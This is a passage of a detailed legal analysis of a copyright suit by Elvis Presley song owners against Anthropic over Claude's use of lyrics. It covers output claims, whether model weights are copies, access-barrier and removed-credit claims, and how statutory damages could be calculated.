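The publishers might have argued that Anthropic showed the necessary intent by training Claude to answer requests for lyrics, but they gave up both secondary claims in the first Concord suit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in its April 24 order that their vicarious claim in the second suit relied on nearly the same allegations, and they dropped that claim too. *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* (Wieduwilt) reports that they can refile that claim because Judge Lee approved its withdrawal without prejudice.

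Wieduwilt attributes both retreats to *Cox*. The connection is clearer for contributory infringement, the issue the Court decided. Vicarious infringement depends on control and profit, so the publishers may have had other reasons to drop that claim, such as wanting a simpler case before summary judgment.

Evidence about the guardrails could still matter in the Presley case. If Anthropic received repeated notices that Claude was reproducing Presley lyrics and did little in response, the song owners could use those notices to argue that any direct infringement was willful.

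### If the model itself is a copy

The song owners also allege that every new version of Claude contains copies of their lyrics. If that is true, Anthropic makes another copy whenever it finishes a model or loads one onto a new server. The owners would not need to find a user who had received their lyrics, and *Cox* would be irrelevant.

US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which people can perceive it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A compressed music file on a hard drive qualifies, even though nobody could read the song from the stored numbers. The song owners can argue that a model that reliably returns the words of "Don't Be Cruel" also qualifies.

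However, a music file produces the same song every time, while a model may return a lyric correctly for one request and get it wrong for the next. The information is also spread across weights that the model uses for everything else. An owner could answer by measuring how likely a model is to reproduce a particular passage, as Cooper and colleagues did. Their results suggest that a model can contain a copy of one work and almost nothing of another.

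European judges reached different conclusions in two rulings a week apart in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich case over nine German songs, OpenAI argued that its models held only what they had learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for any lyrics in the replies. The court rejected both arguments. It compared the songs with the replies and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It ruled that memorizing the songs was copying under German law, and that OpenAI was responsible for the replies because simple requests were enough to produce them.

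In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom, and its claim over output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs.

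The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce the nine lyrics, while the English judge found that the model in her case held no copies. Together, the rulings suggest that the answer depends on whether the model has memorized the particular work. Neither ruling is necessarily final. OpenAI could appeal the Munich judgment when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

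American judges haven't settled the question either. In November 2023 Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models themselves as adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick of the same court let artists proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their work. The US Copyright Office's 2025 report supports the view that a model's weights may be a copy of a work if the model has memorized a substantial part of it, which is close to the position the two European cases suggest.

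The theory would not necessarily defeat fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and he still ruled that training was fair use. He stressed that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them.

The theory is worth pursuing mainly for the best-known songs. It would add little to the damages for a song if the copy made for training already infringes. It may be most useful in supporting the request to destroy Claude's weights.

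### What the November 4 order dismissed

The November 4 order in the second Concord suit dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei, Law360 reports. Amodei had challenged only the direct infringement claim over torrenting, so the order must have dismissed that claim. The publishers had argued that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorizes or directs the copying, according to PayAuthors. This part of the ruling has little direct effect on the Presley case if, as it appears, the song owners sued only Anthropic.

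Anthropic had also challenged the claims over Claude's output and the removal of credits. At least one of those claims must also have been dismissed, and possibly both. If the output claim was dismissed, the most likely reason is the lack of examples. The publishers had alleged that Claude "has generated and continues to generate responses reproducing those lyrics", as Music Business Worldwide reports, but they had not quoted any such responses. Anthropic relied partly on *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which another judge in the same court dismissed a claim because the plaintiffs had not identified any output substantially similar to their books.

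Anthropic had asked the judge to dismiss the output claim permanently, but she gave the publishers another chance. It is unclear whether they have filed a new complaint.

### What the order could mean for the Presley case

The Presley complaint has the same weakness. Anthropic will probably argue that examples involving other owners' songs cannot support a claim over these 274, and a judge who accepted Anthropic's argument in the second Concord suit would have good reason to agree.

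The objection is to the missing examples, not to output claims in general. In December 2025, a New York federal judge ruled in a case against OpenAI that copyright owners can state a valid claim over infringing AI output, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. The Presley owners could save their claim by finding replies from Claude that match their lyrics. Federal rules generally let a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss, so the owners may be able to add examples before a judge rules.

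Evidence that Claude reproduces ten hits would make it more plausible that it also reproduces other famous Presley songs, but would be weak evidence that it reproduces the minor songs from his films. Since all 274 songs can be tested, a judge may be less willing to accept gaps in the evidence than in a case about 20,000 works.

The age of the examples could also be a problem for the song owners. Claude's guardrails were probably weakest before the first Concord suit in October 2023. The song owners sued on October 23, 2026, so anything Claude produced before the Concord suit was more than three years old, and they would have to rely on the discovery rule to sue over it. Recent replies would fall within the time limit, but they would come from models with better guardrails. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic pointed out in its motion against BMG that BMG describes the later guardrails as stronger.

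Finding no recent examples would hurt the owners' fair use argument as well as their output claim. They want to distinguish *Bartz* by arguing that Claude gives users infringing copies. If they can find only old copies, or copies produced by determined efforts to defeat the guardrails, their case will look more like *Bartz*.

Anthropic will want to know how the owners obtained any examples they find. In the first Concord suit, it asked the court in December 2025 to make the publishers hand over the prompts and results from their investigators' tests, Law360 reports. The request makes sense because a success rate is better evidence than a few selected successes. If a tester got a Presley lyric once in 500 attempts, an ordinary user is unlikely to have received it, but a lyric that appeared in nine of ten attempts would be very damaging to Anthropic.

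Records of real conversations would be better evidence than tests, because they could show what Claude gave to people unconnected with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the first Concord suit ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies. A random sample of that size could still miss most of the Presley songs. If one conversation in a million included a request for a Presley lyric, the sample would contain only about five such requests. The song owners would do better to ask Anthropic to search all the conversations it has kept for distinctive lines from each song, although Anthropic would probably object to the cost and the effect on users' privacy.

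## The claims about access barriers and removed credits

The owners allege in Count II that Anthropic got past access barriers to reach the lyrics, and in Count III that it removed the songwriters' credits. Each count carries its own damages, and either could survive a ruling that Anthropic's copying was fair use. Count II looks weaker for now because no public evidence shows that Anthropic got past a barrier to reach a Presley lyric. The lyrics cases include more specific allegations about removed credits, but in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit made it much harder to win a claim over credits missing from an AI model's replies.

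### What the song owners must show about a barrier

The song owners need to prove that a technological measure controlled access to their lyrics and that Anthropic circumvented it. Under section 1201, a measure controls access if people normally have to supply information or complete a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Typing a password or solving a CAPTCHA fits that description. Circumvention includes avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without the owner's authority.

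A measure that restricts only copying does not count as an access barrier. If a site lets anyone read a lyric but disables copy and paste, a visitor who finds a way to copy the words has not violated this part of the law.

Count II probably covers far fewer lyrics than Count I. Anthropic did not have to bypass anything to download Common Crawl, The Pile or books from Library Genesis, because other people had already collected that text and made it freely available. Count II would therefore mainly cover the lyrics that Anthropic's own crawler took from protected sites.

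Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report from May 2025, that its crawler does not access password-protected pages or pages that require a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. The websites' logs would be better evidence, because this is the company's own account and may not describe what the crawler did in earlier years.

### Logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs

| Barrier | How a crawler might get past it | Main difficulty for the song owners |
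|---|---|---|
| Login | Use a shared or fake account | Judges disagree about whether entering a working password is circumvention |
| Paywall | Pose as a subscriber, or ignore the script that hides the text | Some sites send the full text to every visitor |
| CAPTCHA | Solve it with software, or pay people to solve it | The barrier must operate with the copyright owner's authority |

A login is the clearest access barrier, but courts have disagreed about what counts as bypassing one. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York federal judge held that using someone else's valid password was not circumvention, because the password system had worked as designed. A California federal judge took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). Neither decision binds the judge in the Presley case.

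Some paywalled sites send the lyrics only to subscribers. Others send the whole page to everyone and use a script to cover it for people who haven't paid, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full lyrics. The song owners could call this bypassing the paywall, but Anthropic could reply that the site had sent it the text.

An older ruling supports treating a CAPTCHA as an access barrier. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal judge in Los Angeles found that Ticketmaster would probably win its claim against a company whose software got past the CAPTCHA on Ticketmaster's ticket pages.

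A 2026 ruling in the Northern District of California is less encouraging for the song owners. Google sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, for getting past SearchGuard, a system much like a CAPTCHA. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a small test that an ordinary browser completes automatically and most scraping programs fail. The judge dismissed the complaint but allowed Google to try again.

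In the order, which Techdirt's post collection *dmca 1201* quotes at length, the judge reasoned that section 1201 does not apply when the search results behind the barrier contain no copyrighted content. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google also failed to show that it ran the system with the authority of the copyright owners whose material appeared in its results.

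The Presley owners are in a better position than Google on both points. The pages at issue contain copyrighted lyrics, and the owners say they control those copyrights. But they still have to show a connection between themselves and each site's barrier. A license requiring the site to keep scrapers out would be good evidence. If the site added a CAPTCHA only to reduce the load on its servers, Anthropic could argue that the barrier had nothing to do with the song owners.

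### Pages that anyone can read

Many lyrics sites show the words to any visitor. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that scraping an open website cannot violate section 1201, whatever measures the site uses to discourage it. On this view, a site that lets anyone read a page is not controlling access to it.

The opposing argument is that a site can admit human readers and still exclude programs. The recording industry has made a similar argument against Yout, a service that saves YouTube videos as files. Yout says there is no access barrier because anyone with a browser can watch the videos. The Recording Industry Association of America answers that permission to watch a stream does not include permission to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). A Connecticut federal judge ruled against Yout in 2022, and Yout appealed.

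Many sites list the pages crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a New York federal judge held on December 15, 2025, that ignoring the file does not violate section 1201, because a written request to stay out is not a barrier. Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in an AI copyright case. If the "similar barriers" in the Presley complaint are robots.txt files, this part of Count II will probably fail.

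Owners of YouTube videos have done better in their suits over AI training. On October 2, 2026, a California federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Judges have also allowed scraping claims to proceed against Snap and Apple, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). A New York judge did the same in a case against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

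The ByteDance ruling should help the song owners because it suggests that a work can have an access barrier even when the public can view it for free, as with most YouTube videos. But YouTube streams its videos through a player and tries to stop people from saving them, while an ordinary lyrics page sends its text straight to the browser. YouTube is more comparable to streaming services that show lyrics only inside their players.

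The owners would have a better chance of surviving a motion to dismiss if they named a site, described its barrier, and explained how Anthropic's crawler got through. A general list of logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs would not show which of them Anthropic met.

### Fair use and circumvention

It is unsettled whether Anthropic could use fair use as a defense to Count II. By its terms, Section 1201 does not affect defenses to copyright infringement, "including fair use". Anthropic could argue that Congress wanted to protect people who bypass a barrier for a lawful purpose. The song owners would answer that circumvention is a separate violation, so a defense to infringement does not apply to it.

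The Second Circuit rejected the fair use argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the owner of a work can sue over the circumvention of an access barrier even if no infringement follows, but it expressly left open whether fair use could be a defense. *MDY* therefore helps the song owners keep Count II separate from Count I, but it does not guarantee that Count II would survive a fair use ruling.

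### The two states of mind in Count III

To win their claim that Anthropic removed credits, the song owners must show that a copy of the lyric carried copyright management information and that Anthropic intentionally removed or altered it without permission. They must also show that Anthropic knew or had reason to know that this would aid or conceal infringement. Some courts call these two mental requirements "double scienter", from a legal term for guilty knowledge.

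Section 1202 separately forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed this information. The requirement about aiding or concealing infringement applies to that claim too.

*Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018) shows how hard the second requirement can be to meet. Two real estate photographers sued a company whose software deleted identifying data from their image files. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because the photographers had no evidence that it knew, or had reason to know, that the deletion would help anyone infringe. It was not enough that someone might misuse an unlabeled photograph.

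### Why Anthropic allegedly chose Newspaper

The most specific allegation about credits in the lyrics cases is that Anthropic tested three text-extraction programs, Readability, Newspaper and jusText, and chose Newspaper because it removed credits. These programs keep the main text of a web page and discard the rest. Firefox's reader view, which hides menus and advertisements, is based on Readability.

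In the first Concord suit, the publishers describe a test page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. They say that jusText left all three in place, while Newspaper removed them, and that Anthropic considered this "a significant improvement".

The table below applies the alleged difference to an invented lyrics page. Actual results would depend on the page's code and the program's settings.

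| Text on the invented page | Newspaper | jusText |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Artists, Top 100 | Drops | Drops |
| Written by Ada Finch and Joe Marlow | Drops | Keeps |
| You left your coat on the ferry rail, / and I let the last boat go | Keeps | Keeps |
| © 1958 Quillwater Music | Drops | Keeps |
| Fans also like (followed by links) | Drops | Drops |

The song owners would focus on the second and fourth rows, where the program keeps Finch and Marlow's words but drops their names and their publisher's notice.

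Anthropic has a plausible innocent explanation for the removal of copyright notices. Extraction programs select text by features such as long passages, ordinary sentences and few links. A copyright notice is short and usually sits at the bottom of the page, so a program may discard it for the same reason it discards a menu. Developers have good reason to remove page footers, because a model trained on millions of them may start adding them to its answers. Newspaper also removed the footnotes from the test page, so the "improvement" may just have been cleaner text.

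Newspaper was also a familiar tool. In their 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei reported using Newspaper and another program, Dragnet, to extract text from web pages. This makes it less likely that Anthropic chose Newspaper specifically to hide infringement, though it doesn't rule that out.

Internal messages about the test should settle much of this dispute. Complaints about clutter would help Anthropic, while worries that copyright notices might appear in Claude's replies would help the song owners. The song owners should also ask whether Anthropic kept the titles and authors' names that Newspaper can save separately from the main text.

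### Judge Lee's rulings of March and October 2025

Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' first claim over credits in March 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the publishers had not given specific facts showing that Anthropic intentionally removed the credits. It also reports that they had not adequately alleged that Anthropic knew its training process would aid or conceal infringement.

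The publishers added the allegation about Newspaper, and in October 2025 the judge let the claim proceed. Anthropic did not challenge the first mental requirement at that stage. It argued that the publishers' facts showed at most "Anthropic's desire to remove CMI", and not why it wanted to.

In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lee relied on two allegations to infer that Anthropic had reason to know that removing credits would conceal its own infringement. The publishers said that some of Anthropic's founders knew that language models memorize and repeat a lot of text, and that the company then chose the program that removed more of the credits. If Claude had added "© 1958 Quillwater Music" to a lyric, for example, a user could have guessed that Anthropic had trained it on a copyrighted page.

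This reasoning is enough to show a plausible claim, but it may not persuade a jury in the Presley case. If Claude recited "All Shook Up", most people would recognize the song without a copyright notice. Removing the credits might do more to hide the source of an obscure song, which Claude is less likely to have memorized.

The judge also allowed the claim that Anthropic distributed lyrics without their credits through Claude's replies. Anthropic did not dispute at that stage that the replies left out the credits. The Ninth Circuit's decision the following September put this part of the claim in doubt.

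### What the Ninth Circuit decided in *Doe v. GitHub*

Anonymous programmers had published code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Many licenses for such code let people reuse it if they keep the author's name and the copyright notice. The programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two AI tools that write code. They said the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the names and notices.

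The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller (2026) wrote that they had not stated a claim because, by their own account, the tools do not "remove or alter" copyright management information on any existing copy of a protected work. Instead, the tools "create new works that never contained that information".

The programmers' claim failed even though their examples included code that Copilot had reproduced "essentially verbatim". If Claude recited "Return to Sender" word for word without naming its writers, the missing credit alone would probably not violate section 1202 either. The recitation could still infringe the copyright under Count I.

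Before the ruling, a broader reading of the law had some support. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, described section 1202 as requiring people who copy a work to copy its credits too. The Ninth Circuit instead required facts showing that the defendant removed the credits.

Two groups that filed briefs supporting the defendants' position welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the programmers had tried to stretch a narrow law into a new source of liability. *Doe v. Github* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, acknowledges that the decision is not a blanket defense for AI companies. Similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that a defendant removed the credits.

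### Removal before training

The court in *GitHub* did not decide whether a company violates section 1202 by removing credits from text before training a model on it. The programmers tried to argue on appeal that it does, but the court declined to consider the argument because they had not properly raised it earlier.

The court's reasoning may even help the song owners with this part of their claim. If Anthropic downloaded a lyrics page and used Newspaper to delete the writers' names, it turned a copy with credits into one without them. That is much closer to removing information than writing a new text without it would be.

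Anthropic could answer that Newspaper leaves the downloaded page intact and saves selected text in a new file. The song owners have the stronger argument here, since otherwise anyone could avoid section 1202 by making a second copy without the credits. But Anthropic also argues that the law covers only removal from a complete work, and a page of lyrics doesn't include the song's music.

Another possible objection is that nobody is injured when a company removes credits from its private files. New York federal judges have disagreed about this in news publishers' cases against OpenAI. One dismissed *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* in 2024 because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury, while another let *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI* continue. The Ninth Circuit allowed the programmers in *GitHub* to sue because they faced a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code. The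 Presley owners could meet that test more easily if they found recent replies from Claude containing their lyrics.

Anthropic has used *GitHub* in both the Concord and BMG cases. According to PayAuthors, it notified Judge Lee of the decision, said the ruling supported its request for summary judgment on the publishers' claim over credits, and offered to file a short brief. In its October motion against BMG, Anthropic cited the decision to argue that Claude's replies are new works. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic also argued separately that BMG had not plausibly alleged removal during training or the required states of mind. Anthropic therefore seems unwilling to rely on *GitHub* alone.

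Judge Lee may already have applied the decision to the publishers' claim in her November 4 order. Rulings in other cases have differed. The judge in *Ziff Davis* allowed a claim over intentionally removed credits to continue. A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's similar suit against Meta over AI training but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

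The Presley owners would also have to show that the copy Anthropic started with had credits. Lyrics in YouTube captions may never have had any. EleutherAI had already used jusText to extract the text of the Common Crawl pages in The Pile, so Anthropic may not be responsible for any missing credits there.

### Fair use and removed credits

Fair use could defeat Count III indirectly. In June 2025, two days after ruling that Meta's training was fair use, Judge Chhabria rejected the *Kadrey* authors' claim that Meta had removed copyright information from their books. He reasoned that if the copying was lawful, Meta could not have removed the information to conceal an infringement.

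The song owners can argue that the law also covers infringement by other people, such as Claude's users, and that *Kadrey* does not bind their judge. But if they rely on Anthropic concealing its own copying, their theory closely resembles the one that failed in *Kadrey*. Under Judge Chhabria's reasoning, a ruling that training on web lyrics was fair use would defeat the claim that Anthropic hid that training by removing credits.

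The result could be different for a lyric from a pirated songbook, because Anthropic is less likely to win on fair use for that copy. But the evidence about Newspaper concerns web pages, so the owners would need separate evidence to use Count III for the songbooks. They would have to show that Anthropic removed credits from the books and had reason to know that this would aid or conceal infringement.

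## How the $41.1 million is calculated and what a court could award

The song owners reach $41.1 million by multiplying their 274 songs by $150,000, the most a court can award for one willfully infringed work. To recover all of it, they would have to win on every song, prove that the infringement was willful, and persuade a jury to award the maximum for each song. Even a fairly successful case could result in a much smaller award. Anthropic could easily pay the full amount, so an order restricting Claude is the larger risk to the company.

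### The calculation

The claim has three parts, one for each count:

- Infringement: 274 × $150,000 = $41,100,000
- Access barriers: 274 × $2,500 = $685,000
- Removed credits: 274 × $25,000 = $6,850,000

The total is $48,635,000, or $177,500 per song.

Press reports differ because some include only the first part. Kreps describes a $41 million lawsuit, while Law360 puts the claim at nearly $50 million. PayAuthors correctly says the $41.1 million covers only Count I.

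### The legal range for 274 songs

A copyright owner can recover statutory damages without proving a loss. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), the normal range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and a finding of willfulness raises the maximum to $150,000. If an infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the award can drop to $200.

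Section 1203 of the U.S. Code sets the amounts for the other two counts at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation involving credits. The owners do not have to prove willfulness to get the top amounts.

The table assumes that the owners win on all 274 songs, with one act of circumvention and one removal of credits per song.

| Award | Infringement | Access barriers | Removed credits | Total |
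|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest normal award | $205,500 | $54,800 | $685,000 | $945,300 |
| Highest without willfulness | $8,220,000 | $685,000 | $6,850,000 | $15,755,000 |
| Highest with willfulness | $41,100,000 | $685,000 | $6,850,000 | $48,635,000 |

Willfulness accounts for almost $33 million of the claim. At the minimum awards, damages for removing the credits would be more than three times the damages for infringement, so Count III could matter a lot if a jury wanted to award very little.

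The *Bartz* settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, according to Silicon Canals. At that rate, the 274 songs would bring about $822,000, or 2% of the $41.1 million.

That rate doesn't predict a verdict, because both sides in *Bartz* gave up the chance of a better result at trial to avoid a worse one. The judge who approved the deal wrote that success at trial "was not assured", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026). Some authors left the settlement and are suing over nearly 500 works, seeking up to $150,000 for each, according to a press release in Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*.

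The number of songs matters as much as the amount per song. If the court found that everything Anthropic did with web lyrics was fair use, and that only ten of the songs were in the pirated books, the owners could recover at most $1.5 million for infringement.

### One award per song

An owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. According to the House committee report printed with section 504, having several owners, exclusive rights or registrations does not multiply the award either. If Anthropic copied "All Shook Up" from 50 websites and trained ten models on it, the maximum is still $150,000, and any co-owners among the plaintiffs would share it.

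Songs in a collection could count as a single work, because Section 504 treats "all the parts of a compilation" as one work when statutory damages are calculated. When Congress considered changing this rule, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL 2008) gave the example of a magazine with 100 photographs. Copying it could cost an infringer up to $150,000 under the existing rule and up to $15 million under the proposed one. Congress kept the existing rule.

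If Anthropic downloaded a pirated book of 50 Presley songs, it could argue that it copied one compilation and owes at most $150,000, while the song owners would ask for $7.5 million.

The owners would probably win this dispute in California. The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value, and in *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting* (1997) it counted episodes of a television series as separate works. Presley's hits came out as singles, and publishers license them individually. The Second Circuit, however, allowed only one award per album in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) because the plaintiffs had issued their songs as albums. Anthropic might use that reasoning against minor film songs that nobody sold or licensed separately.

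### Proving willfulness

In the Ninth Circuit, infringement is willful if the defendant knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights, or deliberately avoided learning the truth. The song owners must prove willfulness.

Anthropic's best answer is that it believed training was fair use. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that continuing to use a work after a complaint is not willful if the user has a reasonable, good-faith belief that the use is lawful. So the publishers' 2023 lawsuit did not automatically make Anthropic's later training willful, especially after the 2025 *Bartz* ruling in favor of training.

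The same belief would not cancel the damages entirely. Section 504 requires courts to waive statutory damages for a reasonable belief in fair use only when the infringer is a nonprofit school, library or archive, a member of its staff, or a public broadcaster. Anthropic would very likely still owe at least $750 per song, because it could hardly prove that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

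Anthropic would have a harder time showing good faith for a song that came from a pirated book. One award covers all infringements of a song, so proof that Anthropic willfully downloaded a songbook could raise the maximum to $150,000 for each song in it, even if the training was an honest mistake. A jury that found willfulness could still award the minimum of $750 per song.

### Registration before infringement

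Section 412 generally rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees when the infringement began before the owner registered the work, but it gives owners a grace period of three months after publication to register. The House committee wanted this rule to give owners a practical reason to register once Congress had made registration optional.

This should be a small problem for the Presley owners, since publishers routinely registered songs in the 1950s and 1960s. The most likely exceptions are later arrangements or new verses with recent registrations.

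Anthropic's newer models would probably not help the owners overcome those exceptions. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit treated a continuing series of similar infringements as beginning with the first one. If Anthropic first copied an arrangement in 2021 and the owner registered it in 2024, a model released in 2026 would probably not make statutory damages available. The owner could still claim its actual losses. By its terms, Section 412 limits only awards for infringement, not damages for removing credits or bypassing access barriers.

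### Counting access barriers and removed credits

The owners assume one violation per song when calculating damages for each of the other counts, but the law sets those damages per act of circumvention or per violation, not per work.

The number of access-barrier violations could be much smaller or larger than 274. If Anthropic's crawler got past one login and then downloaded every Presley lyric on the site, Anthropic could argue that it committed a single violation, for which a court could award at most $2,500. If the crawler had to solve a new CAPTCHA for each page, the owners could argue that each page was a separate violation.

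The possible increase is greater for removed credits. If Anthropic stripped the writers' names from 100 web pages containing the lyrics to "Return to Sender", and each page counted as a violation, the award for that song alone would be between $250,000 and $2.5 million. The owners' request for $25,000 per song is therefore fairly cautious, and they could try to increase it if discovery showed repeated removals.

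Courts may resist counting a very large number of violations. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a Pennsylvania federal judge treated the news agency's distribution of a photograph to many subscribers as one violation. Anthropic could cite that decision if the song owners tried to count each user who received a lyric without its credits as a separate violation.

Judges can also triple damages for a repeat violation within three years of a final judgment over an earlier one, but no such judgment against Anthropic appears to exist. They can reduce the award, even to nothing, if Anthropic proves it had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

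### Who decides the amount

Section 504 provides for statutory damages in the amount "the court considers just", but either side can insist that a jury set the amount. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that the Constitution guarantees this right.

The defendant in that case, C. Elvin Feltner, had objected to a judge's award of $8.8 million for 440 television episodes, or $20,000 each. After Feltner won in the Supreme Court, a jury awarded $72,000 per episode, or $31.68 million in total. At $72,000 each, the award for the 274 Presley songs would be about $19.7 million.

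Juries sometimes award more. In 2013 a New York jury awarded the photographer Daniel Morel the maximum of $150,000 for each of eight photographs of the Haiti earthquake. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded record companies and music publishers $1 billion against Cox, or nearly $100,000 per work, although that award was overturned on appeal.

Jurors can consider the owner's losses, the infringer's gains, and how large an award it would take to deter a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic's wealth could therefore raise the award even if the owners' losses were small. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell argue similarly in the complaint in their own case, quoted by Hong, that the *Bartz* settlement is "obviously not a large enough settlement to deter" a company with Anthropic's valuation.

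A judge can reduce an award so large that it violates the constitutional right to due process, but the standard is difficult to meet. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a statutory penalty is invalid only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Court upheld an award of $75 for a railway overcharge of 66 cents, more than 110 times the overcharge.

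The Ninth Circuit applied this test to a total of about $925 million for illegal telephone calls in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). It accepted that many small awards could add up to an unconstitutional total and sent the case back to the trial judge. That argument is much more useful to Anthropic in the second Concord suit, which covers 21,231 works, than in the Presley case. Even if a fair license fee were only $5,000 per song, the maximum infringement award would be 30 times the fee, well below the ratio in *Williams*.

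### Actual losses and Anthropic's profits

Until final judgment, the song owners can instead choose to recover their actual losses and Anthropic's profits from the infringement. They would have little reason to, because both would be hard to prove and probably small.

The main loss would be the license fee Anthropic did not pay. To estimate it, a court asks what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Nobody appears to have sold lyrics to a chatbot developer for training, so an expert would have to work from less similar deals. The Ninth Circuit is wary of such estimates. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), it agreed that a jury's $1.3 billion award for a hypothetical software license was too speculative, partly because Oracle had never sold a comparable license.

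To recover an infringer's profits in the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner must first present evidence linking the infringer's revenue to the infringement. The owner then has to prove only the gross revenue, and the infringer must prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. In *Mackie v. Rieser* (2002), an artist whose work the Seattle Symphony had used in a brochure could not recover a share of the orchestra's ticket sales, since nobody could tell how many people had bought tickets because of the image.

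The song owners would find it even harder to show that anyone paid for Claude because of the Presley lyrics. If a court accepted Anthropic's account that lyrics are a byproduct, it would attribute almost all of the profit to other factors.

The songs' share of Anthropic's revenue could be small. If revenue were divided in proportion to the words in the training text, and the lyrics made up one word in 3.6 million, as estimated earlier for a single copy of each song, all 274 songs together would account for roughly $4,700 of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. With 100 copies of each lyric, the total would be about $470,000. These figures are before expenses, and Anthropic reported an operating loss for the quarter.

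A court would not have to divide profits by word count. The owners could reasonably argue that a famous chorus is worth more than an average sentence, but they would need evidence, such as records of how often subscribers ask for Presley songs.

The *Bartz* authors faced the same difficulty. Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025) reported that they were unlikely to prove lost sales and would probably rely on statutory damages. Evidence of loss is still relevant to statutory damages because, according to the House committee report, a court may consider actual losses and profits when it picks a figure within the range. Anthropic would therefore probably present its low estimates.

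Whichever side wins can also ask for its attorney's fees, which could total millions of dollars. The judge decides whether to award them. After the musician John Fogerty defeated a claim that he had copied his own earlier song, the courts ordered the company that sued him to pay about $1.3 million toward his legal costs.

### How the claim compares with the other suits

The Presley claim is small because it covers few songs. The publishers in the second Concord suit use the same maximums of $150,000 per work and $25,000 per removed credit, according to IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (2026). Wieduwilt's *Music publishers file $3 billion lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated sheet music* explains that their $3 billion figure is 20,517 works multiplied by $150,000.

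The song owners' $41.1 million is a little over 1% of that amount and just over half of BMG's possible $74 million. The larger figures are no more certain than the song owners', as the November dismissal of some claims in the second Concord suit shows.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing on November 2, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it took in an amount equal to the song owners' full $48.6 million about every six hours and twenty minutes, and an amount equal to the $205,500 minimum in less than two minutes.

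Paying the Presley owners could still be expensive if it led other owners to expect the same rate. At $150,000 per work, the second Concord suit alone would cost about $3.18 billion, or nearly a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

### Why a court order could matter more

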